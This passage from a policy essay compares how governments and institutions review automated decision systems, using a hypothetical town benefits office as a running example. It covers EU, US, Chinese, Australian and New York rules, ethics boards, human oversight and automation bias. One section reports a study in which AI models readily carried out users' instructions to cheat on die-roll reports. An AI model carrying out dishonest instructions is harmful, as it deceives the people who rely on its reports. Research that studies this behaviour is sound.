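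Public bodies also have to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, where tenants and journalists can examine it. The EU's AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching certain duties. These include the main duties of deployers in Article 26, but not the assessment required by Article 27, so penalties for skipping it depend on national law.

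The assessment overlaps with others that EU law requires. Chiara and Galli compare it with two of them, one for data protection and one for the systemic risks of large online platforms. The benefits office would often need the data protection assessment as well. Article 27 makes the new assessment a supplement to that one, so the office doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

### The delay to December 2027

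The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Commission proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn general duties, such as using sufficiently representative data, into tests that a company can carry out. Without them, a vendor might spend heavily on compliance and then discover that it had measured the wrong thing. Small vendors would suffer most, since they can't afford to do the work twice.

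This is a good argument for delaying the developer's duties but a weaker one for delaying Article 27. A town can write down who might lose their home without a technical standard. But it also needs to know how accurate the software is and where it fails, and the EU postponed the vendor's duty to supply that information too. A large city that wanted to write its assessment early could probably get the information by making it a condition of the contract, but a small town may have to take what the vendor offers.

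The delay lasts sixteen months, during which the benefits office would decide 16,000 claims. If the software wrongly refused half of all self-employed tenants, as in the earlier example, that would be 960 wrongful refusals. An assessment might not have prevented them, but during the delay nobody would have been required to check for them.

Delaying the rules can also leave more systems exempt long afterwards. Under the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the rules began to apply were exempt until their design changed significantly, but those meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030. If the same exemption follows the new date, software that banks and insurers start using before December 2027 may stay exempt until it is significantly redesigned. Vendors would then have a reason to launch early and change little afterwards.

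### Testing, waivers and pilots in the United States

American federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effects on someone. Decisions about access to government benefits are a typical example.

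This is narrower than the Canadian rule, which covers software that merely assists a decision. Whether a recommendation is a principal basis for a decision depends on how caseworkers use it. If they let the software decide in practice, its recommendation should count, but the stricter rules won't apply until the agency discovers and admits that this is happening. An agency that never measured how often its staff disagree with the software could sincerely believe that its system was not high-impact.

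Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on people and its costs. Someone in the agency who didn't build the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Comparing benefit and cost is useful because the agency has to state what it would gain from the system as well as what might go wrong. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who use it and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

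An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system, but must conclude in writing that meeting them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first reason is sound, since people could die while software that detects dangerous food undergoes a long test. The second is open to abuse, because an agency with a large backlog can easily come to regard any delay as unacceptable. Agencies have to report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary of them, so outsiders can at least see how often officers use this power.

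Pilots are the other exception. An agency can skip the required practices for a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency should still apply the practices where it can and let people choose whether to take part. The argument for this exception is that some faults show up only in a live trial, as happened in Amsterdam, and that a long assessment before every trial would discourage agencies from holding one. But a pilot can cause people to lose money or a home, just as a full launch can. Consent helps only if refusing doesn't leave people worse off. For example, a tenant has little choice if software would decide this week and a caseworker would take three months.

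Canada's approach to pilots is better on this point. It requires an assessment only for tests that affect people, so a department can still learn a good deal before doing one. An American agency could get most of the same protection by running its software in shadow mode first and using its own pilot exemption only for what it can't learn that way, such as how caseworkers respond to the recommendations.

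### Evidence from Australia and New York City

Australia's government has also introduced an impact assessment tool for its agencies. Staff first answer a few questions about the likelihood and severity of various harms. If they rate every risk as low, they can stop there; otherwise, they complete a longer assessment. This saves agencies a lot of paperwork for harmless uses, and unlike Canada's total score, it doesn't let a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another. But it relies heavily on the initial ratings, and the officials who designed Robodebt might well have rated the risk of false debts as low.

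Since February 2025, Australian agencies have also had to publish statements about how they use AI. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that many of these statements were hard to find or told readers little. A short statement is much easier to produce than an impact assessment, so poor statements are some reason to doubt that agencies will do assessments well when fewer people are watching.

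New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. To use the software, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates selected and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the software selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.3 and keep using the software, although it would risk a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

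The summaries must be public, so Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for them on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some of them may not use such software. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. A company can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignored the law. Employers may also have a reason to stay silent, since a published audit with poor results could help a rejected candidate in court.

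Official enforcement hasn't resolved the uncertainty. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the responsible city department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests the department didn't check carefully, but the auditors couldn't confirm their cases, partly because they too had to guess which companies the law covered. The city could remove much of this guesswork by requiring employers that use screening software but consider themselves exempt to publish a sentence explaining why.

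## Who carries out the review, and can they say no?

New York leaves employers to judge whether its hiring law applies to them, and a Canadian department picks the experts who review its system. The benefits office would have even more freedom if it held a review voluntarily. It could ask its own lawyers, hire a consultant or set up a committee that includes tenants, and any of these might find that the software treats self-employed tenants unfairly. That finding will change little if the town has already signed a five-year contract, or if the manager who appointed the reviewers can ignore them. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop Smart Check, but it could only advise.

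### China's ethics committees

China has given reviewers much more formal power. In March 2026, its industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued trial Measures for the ethics review of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial English translation. Where the Measures don't cover an issue, general rules for science and technology from 2023 apply. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates those rules.

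The 2023 rules require any organisation that works in a field such as AI to have an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs reads the 2026 Measures as extending this duty to every university, research institution and company that develops AI. But the relevant article refers back to the 2023 rule, so the duty may be narrower. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee can't do the work adequately, must use a service centre, which is a specialist body that local or national authorities supervise.

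A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. The organisation must provide staff, offices and money, and ensure the committee can work independently. But the rules set no minimum number of outsiders, so a company could apparently fill six of the seven seats with its own employees.

Before a project starts, its leader submits a file with three parts. The first is a plan that covers the funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the testing methods, the intended product and the people it is for. The second forecasts the ethical risks and explains how the team will monitor them and respond to an emergency. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee then examines six matters, which the table lists along with a question the committee might ask about the benefits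 software for each.

| Matter | What the committee examines | A question about the benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | The project's scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks | How many wrongful refusals would faster decisions be worth? |
| Fairness | The choice of training data, the design of the model, and steps against bias and exploitation | Were past caseworkers too strict with self-employed tenants? |
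| Control and reliability | How the system copes with unusual conditions, and whether users can intervene | Can a caseworker stop a letter? |
| Transparency | What the developers disclose about the system's purpose, workings and risks | Can the office explain a refusal? |
| Accountability | Whether logs record each step, and whether the staff are qualified | Could someone reconstruct a refusal a year later? |
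| Privacy | How the developers protect personal data | Who can read a tenant's bank records? |

The Measures set no passing scores for any of these, so the result depends heavily on who attends the meeting and how they vote. At least five members from a mix of professions must be present, and under the 2023 rules two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. If five attend, approval needs four votes, so two members can block it. For projects no riskier than daily life, two members can carry out a simplified review, but any doubt or disagreement sends the project to the full procedure. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish within 72 hours.

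Otherwise the committee has 30 days, which it can extend for complex cases. It can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes. If it asks for changes, it reviews the project again afterwards and has to be satisfied with them before the developer can carry on, according to the Chinese text reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026). Geopolitechs mistranslates this option as "approval after modification", which implies that the developer could make the changes and carry on without a second review.

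A project leader who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days. This is a weak safeguard, because the members have to admit that they were wrong. People whom the system will affect have even less recourse. They can report a breach of the rules, as anyone can, but they cannot appeal an approval they think is wrong.

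### The second review by outside experts

Some projects need a second review after the committee has approved them. The current list has three entries:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or personal health is at risk.

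Software that sets drug doses without a doctor's input would be an example of the third. The benefits software would probably not be covered, although losing a home can damage a person's health.

Companies owned by the central government, and institutions directly under it, apply to the relevant ministry for the second review, and everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. The ministry or provincial authority assembles a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the committee that did the first review. The panel has 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. The full text of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), requires two-thirds of the whole panel to agree on its conclusion. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Neither text explicitly requires the committee to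 follow that opinion, but an organisation that starts a listed project without passing the expert review faces penalties, so the panel effectively has a veto.

After approval, the committee generally reviews each project again within 12 months, or within six if the project is on the list, and it can suspend or end the work. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, both reviews start again. Continued oversight may be more useful than a longer initial review for a system that behaves differently in use than in testing, as Smart Check did.

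Article 26 contains a large exception. China already requires registration, filing or approval for some recommendation algorithms, generative AI and deepfake technology. Where those procedures cover ethics, a project may skip the expert review, though it still needs its own committee's approval. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, but an official who registers thousands of algorithms may not examine ethics as closely as five experts would. The exception probably matters most for systems that can steer opinion, because the existing procedures concentrate on those. Most autonomous decision systems in hospitals or factories would presumably still need the expert review.

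Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often committees refuse projects. Committees report annually to a national platform, but the rules don't require them to publish their decisions. The reviewers also aren't independent of the state. In the introduction to its translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET describes the review as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee could therefore be stricter about a system that lets people organise protests than about one that watches people.

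### When an organisation buys a finished system

The Measures mainly cover research and development, and all three entries on the list concern the development of a system. If the benefits office were in China and bought its software, the vendor's committee would review it. The committee would read about the intended uses and users, so it would give tenants some consideration. But it wouldn't know about the town's seasonal workers or how many caseworkers the office planned to keep.

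The office also decides how much authority the software gets. Suppose the vendor's committee approves a program that recommends outcomes, and a year later the town changes a setting so that refusals go out automatically. The software now has decision authority, although nobody has developed anything new. The vendor has to report changes in risk to its committee, but it may never learn of this one. A hospital could also buy a dosing program that reviewers saw as a tool for advising doctors, then let it set doses alone. The hospital would then have a highly autonomous system in a setting with obvious risks to health, though no developer had applied to build one.

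Chinese authorities have some room to close this gap. The Measures apply to research, development and other such activities, and an official could read that wording to include use. An earlier guideline for the city of Chongqing, its Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), lists managing, supplying and using AI among the activities that need review. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in which selected provinces will refine their own rules and try out service centres. If those provinces follow Chongqing, a buyer might need a review of its own.

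### Stanford's condition for research money

Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A team that trains a model on existing data may therefore face no ethics review, even if the model could later harm thousands of people. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review.

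The review depended on a programme that funds AI research at the university. Applicants had to describe their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design would address them. The funder first selected proposals on scientific merit. At least two members of a panel of academics, from departments as different as medicine and philosophy, then read each selected proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discussed the most worrying proposals and asked some teams to respond. The funder withheld the money until the process was over. The panel could recommend rejection, but the funder made the final decision.

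In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six teams with large grants and ten of the 35 with small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students learning for longer. The panel noticed that such software might concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the software with diverse groups of students.

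The panel accepted a weaker promise from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. The panel had asked how the researchers would stop employers from using the sensors to spy on staff. The team first talked about protecting its own data, then agreed to explain the sensors' privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper it published. A company that copies the technology can ignore what a paper recommends, so the promise did little for the workers the panel was worried about.

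Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the paper, puts the uncertainty range for the 58% figure at 37% to 77%. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects responded. If the review had no influence on the other twelve, the true share would be nearer 40%. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because they liked the idea of the review.

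The panel's written comments are better evidence, because they don't rely on anyone's opinion of the process. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. This didn't always change the research, however. In interviews with researchers from fifteen projects, only four people could name a specific change. One of them reorganised the whole project around privacy. Another interviewee said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so it was too late to act on them.

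Conferences that review papers for ethics face this problem with almost every submission. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. Stanford's panel recommended no refusals in its first year, but a conference can only refuse to publish work that researchers have already done.

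Stanford still runs its ethics review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the funder's latest call for proposals, requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the review's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. As written, these criteria could now allow an excellent proposal to win funding despite a poor recommendation.

### Company ethics boards

A company that appoints an ethics board can usually also dissolve it. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google ended the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met. This suggests that a board needs to be acceptable to the people it is meant to reassure, which Google hadn't established before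 naming the members. The episode provides little evidence about whether such a council could have influenced Google's products.

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, took its ethics board more seriously for several years. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and members voted eight to four against it. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned in protest a few days later, and Axon paused the project.

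The board had no power when it mattered, since Axon announced something much more ambitious than the trial the board had just rejected. The resignations did embarrass Axon into stopping, but they also meant that those nine people would not be there to warn the company the next time it wanted to arm a drone.

Companies have since tried other arrangements. Axon set up a new advisory council. Microsoft has run an ethics review of its research since 2013, which Bernstein and colleagues praise for considering effects on whole communities as well as research participants. In September 2024 OpenAI gave its board's safety committee authority, together with the full board, to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors have legal powers that outside advisers lack, but they also have duties to the company whose product they would be delaying.

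### Senior officials and autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense reviews some weapons twice. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The department's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the head of acquisition, before troops can use it. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

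These reviewers aren't independent of the department, but they rank well above the team that wants to build the weapon. At the first review, they can refuse before the team has spent much money, which is a large advantage over a review held when the weapon is ready. The later review can use evidence from tests. The benefits office could likewise hold one review before it signs the vendor's contract and another before it lets the software send letters.

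Under the Directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises are also exempt from the review, including those that protect bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks. A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption exists because there is no time for a review when a missile is incoming. But the decision to set up a battery that way is made long beforehand, when there is plenty of time for one.

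### Evaluators inside the company

Most reviewers so far depend on documents the applicant wrote. Stanford's panel read what the researchers chose to tell it, and a Chinese committee works from the developer's file. Someone inside the company could look for what the file leaves out.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to doing so and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. In early October the pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. Much will depend on the terms. An evaluator who can read internal test results but needs the company's permission to publish may know more than any outside critic but be less free to speak. Evaluators who work in the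 company's offices will also find it harder to accuse people they see every day.

A very good evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI might learn exactly how a model behaves, but like a Chinese developer's committee, she wouldn't see the benefits office connect it to the system that sends letters to tenants.

### Is a committee without a veto only for show?

The table compares what happens when different reviewers object.

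| Reviewers | Who chooses them | When they review | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees under China's Measures | The organisation itself | Before the project, then usually every year | The project can't start, or has to stop |
| Expert panels under China's Measures | Provincial or national authorities | After the committee approves | In effect, the project can't start |
| Stanford's panel in its first year | The academics who run the review | Before the funder releases the money | The team must respond, but the funder decides |
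| Axon's former board | The company | When the company consulted it | The company decided |
| US officials under Directive 3000.09 | The government | Before development and before use | The weapon needs a waiver |

A review body may have power or independence without having both. A Chinese committee can say no to the organization it reviews, but may consist almost entirely of that organization's employees. Axon's outside reviewers could speak freely but could not stop the company. If employees are afraid to use their veto, independent advice is more useful.

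Critics who call advisory committees a show are right that managers listen more carefully when something depends on it. At Stanford, the sixteen teams that the panel questioned were waiting for money, and all of them answered. Among researchers whom the panel did not ask to respond, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to. This is evidence for making review compulsory, but it doesn't show that reviewers need a veto, because Stanford's panel got its answers without one.

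A veto can also make the review worse. People who need approval have a reason to hide problems from whoever gives it, so an adviser who can't block a project may hear about its faults sooner. Early applicants at Stanford named the risks of their projects and then argued that those risks were unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific countermeasures. Bernstein and colleagues wanted the panellists to coach researchers, but found that the panellists tended to act as judges. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, observe that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose also reviewing how the research turned out.

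Reviewers also make mistakes, and a veto makes their wrong objections final. In an invented example, a committee reviews 100 proposals, of which 10 would do serious harm. It objects to 6 of the harmful ones and, wrongly, to 9 of the 90 sound ones. With a veto, it stops all 15. If it could only advise, managers might accept 4 of the 6 good objections and 3 of the 9 bad ones. The veto would therefore stop two more harmful projects, but also six more sound ones. It would be worth having only if a harmful project did more than three times as much damage as losing a sound one. That seems likely for software that can wrongly cause people to lose their homes, but not for software that sorts an office's incoming mail.

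The example assumes that managers can tell good objections from bad ones. If they overrule whatever is inconvenient, they might accept only 2 of the 6 good objections and still accept 3 of the 9 bad ones. A veto would then stop four more harmful projects than advice would, and still six more sound ones. So the case for advisers is strongest where the person who overrules them has to answer for it. In a town, there is a good argument that elected councillors should decide how to treat tenants, rather than a committee of experts, because tenants can vote the councillors out.

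Reviewers could instead have the power to delay. If they objected to the benefits software, the manager could not launch it until the town council had read their objections, heard her reply and voted in public. The council would make the final decision, but the manager could not treat the reviewers' report as a formality. She would also have to persuade councillors who had not chosen the vendor and wouldn't be blamed for the backlog if they rejected the software.

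## Can a human who checks each decision replace a prior review?

The benefits manager might hope to avoid the council's questions by promising that a caseworker will check every decision, but this promise doesn't specify how thorough the check will be. It is easy to make because the caseworkers already work there, and it seems to answer most objections. If the software treats self-employed tenants unfairly, someone should notice before the letter goes out. However, a caseworker could spend half an hour on a claim or only two seconds, and an organisation chart would show a check either way.

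### What EU law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects her rights. The town has no contract with a tenant who claims housing benefit, and a tenant who needs the money can hardly refuse consent. The office would therefore probably need a law that lets software decide.

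A decision is still "solely" automated if a caseworker routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, for example by clicking "confirm" on each refusal. European data protection authorities set this out in 2018 guidelines, which the Spanish authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. For her involvement to count, the caseworker must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

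In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule to some scores that one company calculates and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

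The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

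The ruling gives legal weight to de facto delegation, but it doesn't specify what percentage counts as "almost all", and an overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the software recommends 800 approvals and 200 refusals, and caseworkers depart from 50 of these recommendations, so the office reports 95% agreement. If all 50 were refusals, the caseworkers overturned a quarter of the recommended refusals, which suggests that they were reading the files. If 48 were approvals and only 2 were refusals, they followed 99% of the recommended refusals.

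Authorities enforce the rule. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes an August 2026 fine against an online platform whose system deactivated the accounts of people who earned money through the platform. It did so for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, without human assessment, and 171 people complained. The company can still appeal.

A company that adds a nominal human check is harder to catch. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation with a person in the process may read the law narrowly and tell people nothing about the software. Those people then cannot discover that the check is empty. She also notes that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of human checkers.

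Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025, replacing the prohibition with a duty to provide safeguards. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment by the British data regulator, says many organisations classify their systems as "decision support". It cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often a check changed anything.

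The EU may also amend its rule. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise draft from the Council's presidency that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

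Even a genuine human decision doesn't remove the duty to assess a system first. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a company that planned to use software to score and rank job applicants and promised that a person would always make the final decision. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned the company that it still had to assess the risks to applicants and, if those risks were likely to be high, complete a full data protection impact assessment before using the tool.

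The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, took a similar position in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* warns that oversight can't make up for bad design, and that an organisation shouldn't launch a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, add that the impact assessment should also examine the human check before anyone relies on it.

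### Do people notice the software's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels is a policy of this kind. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm because they let governments adopt faulty software while appearing careful. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before launch.

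The evidence since then mostly supports his doubts, although it is less bleak than his conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and concentrated in decision-making tasks.

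The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

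The benefits office presumably wants the software because it expects fewer mistakes, but if the software really is more accurate than the caseworkers, their corrections may on average make its decisions worse. The office therefore can't assume that adding a person makes accurate software safer. The check can still have value because a caseworker can listen to a tenant and explain the decision to her, neither of which these experiments measured.

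Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, explains part of the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

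Training in AI doesn't remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI that included checking its answers. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had put errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other. The trial was small, and the doctors couldn't examine a patient or order another test.

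Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in that trial, which helps tenants but doesn't make checking easier. If the benefits software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims, a caseworker who checks 50 claims a day will have two or three to catch each day. If it makes one mistake in 1,000, she will have one to catch about once a month, after approving hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

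### Do people correct discrimination?

Organisations often promise a human check to prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether this works. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender discrimination, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their decisions.

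Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much the same in the United States. They had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time, whichever race it was.

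These participants had no real vacancy to fill, and many professionals would take more care with a real applicant. But we should expect this result even from careful people, because someone who compares a few candidates can't see that the system prefers one race across thousands of applications. The benefits office in the earlier example has the same difficulty. Its software wrongly refuses 60 self-employed tenants a month, but each of the forty caseworkers sees only one or two of these cases, and each refusal may look like an ordinary borderline case. An analyst who compared refusal rates for employed and self-employed tenants could find the pattern in an afternoon.

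### The nearest person takes the blame

A check that fails to protect tenants may still protect the organisation from blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, although she may have had little control over what happened.

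In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

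The driver was at fault, and a prosecutor can reasonably charge someone who watches her phone instead of the road. But before she got into the car, Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours while almost never having to intervene, which people are known to do badly.

A caseworker who gets two minutes per claim can be blamed for mistakes she had no time to catch, because her name is on the refusal letter. When a wrongly refused tenant complains, the manager can point out that a trained member of staff approved the decision. If a named official accepts responsibility before launch, that responsibility should therefore cover mistakes that staff miss because they have too little time. The EDPS similarly wants failures to lead to a search for the underlying cause, not a scapegoat.

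### What people ask machines to do

A caseworker who checks the software's decisions sees what it recommends, but not necessarily what her managers asked it to achieve. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give the instructions. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported each result, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

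The first study randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported their own rolls. The other three had to leave the reporting to a machine, and each group instructed it differently.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Specified what to report for each roll | About 75% |
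| A machine that learned from examples | Chose honest or dishonest data to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants using the rule-following machine had to write down a lie to cheat, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", while those using the dial only had to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can benefit from a lie without telling one. They report in their preprint that the effect appeared both when delegation was required and when it was optional.

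The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, which went either to human agents or to AI models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat fully, although people did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

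The stakes were only a few cents, and developers have since replaced these models. Still, the die-roll task has predicted dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging on public transport, and setting the dial resembles the way managers use software. A benefits manager under pressure to cut spending would probably never tell a caseworker to refuse eligible tenants. But she might well ask the vendor to "minimise overpayments", and the software could do that by refusing anyone whose income was hard to verify. A person who received an improper instruction might refuse or complain, but the caseworkers who check the software's recommendations never receive the instruction, so somebody has to examine it before launch.

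### When checking works

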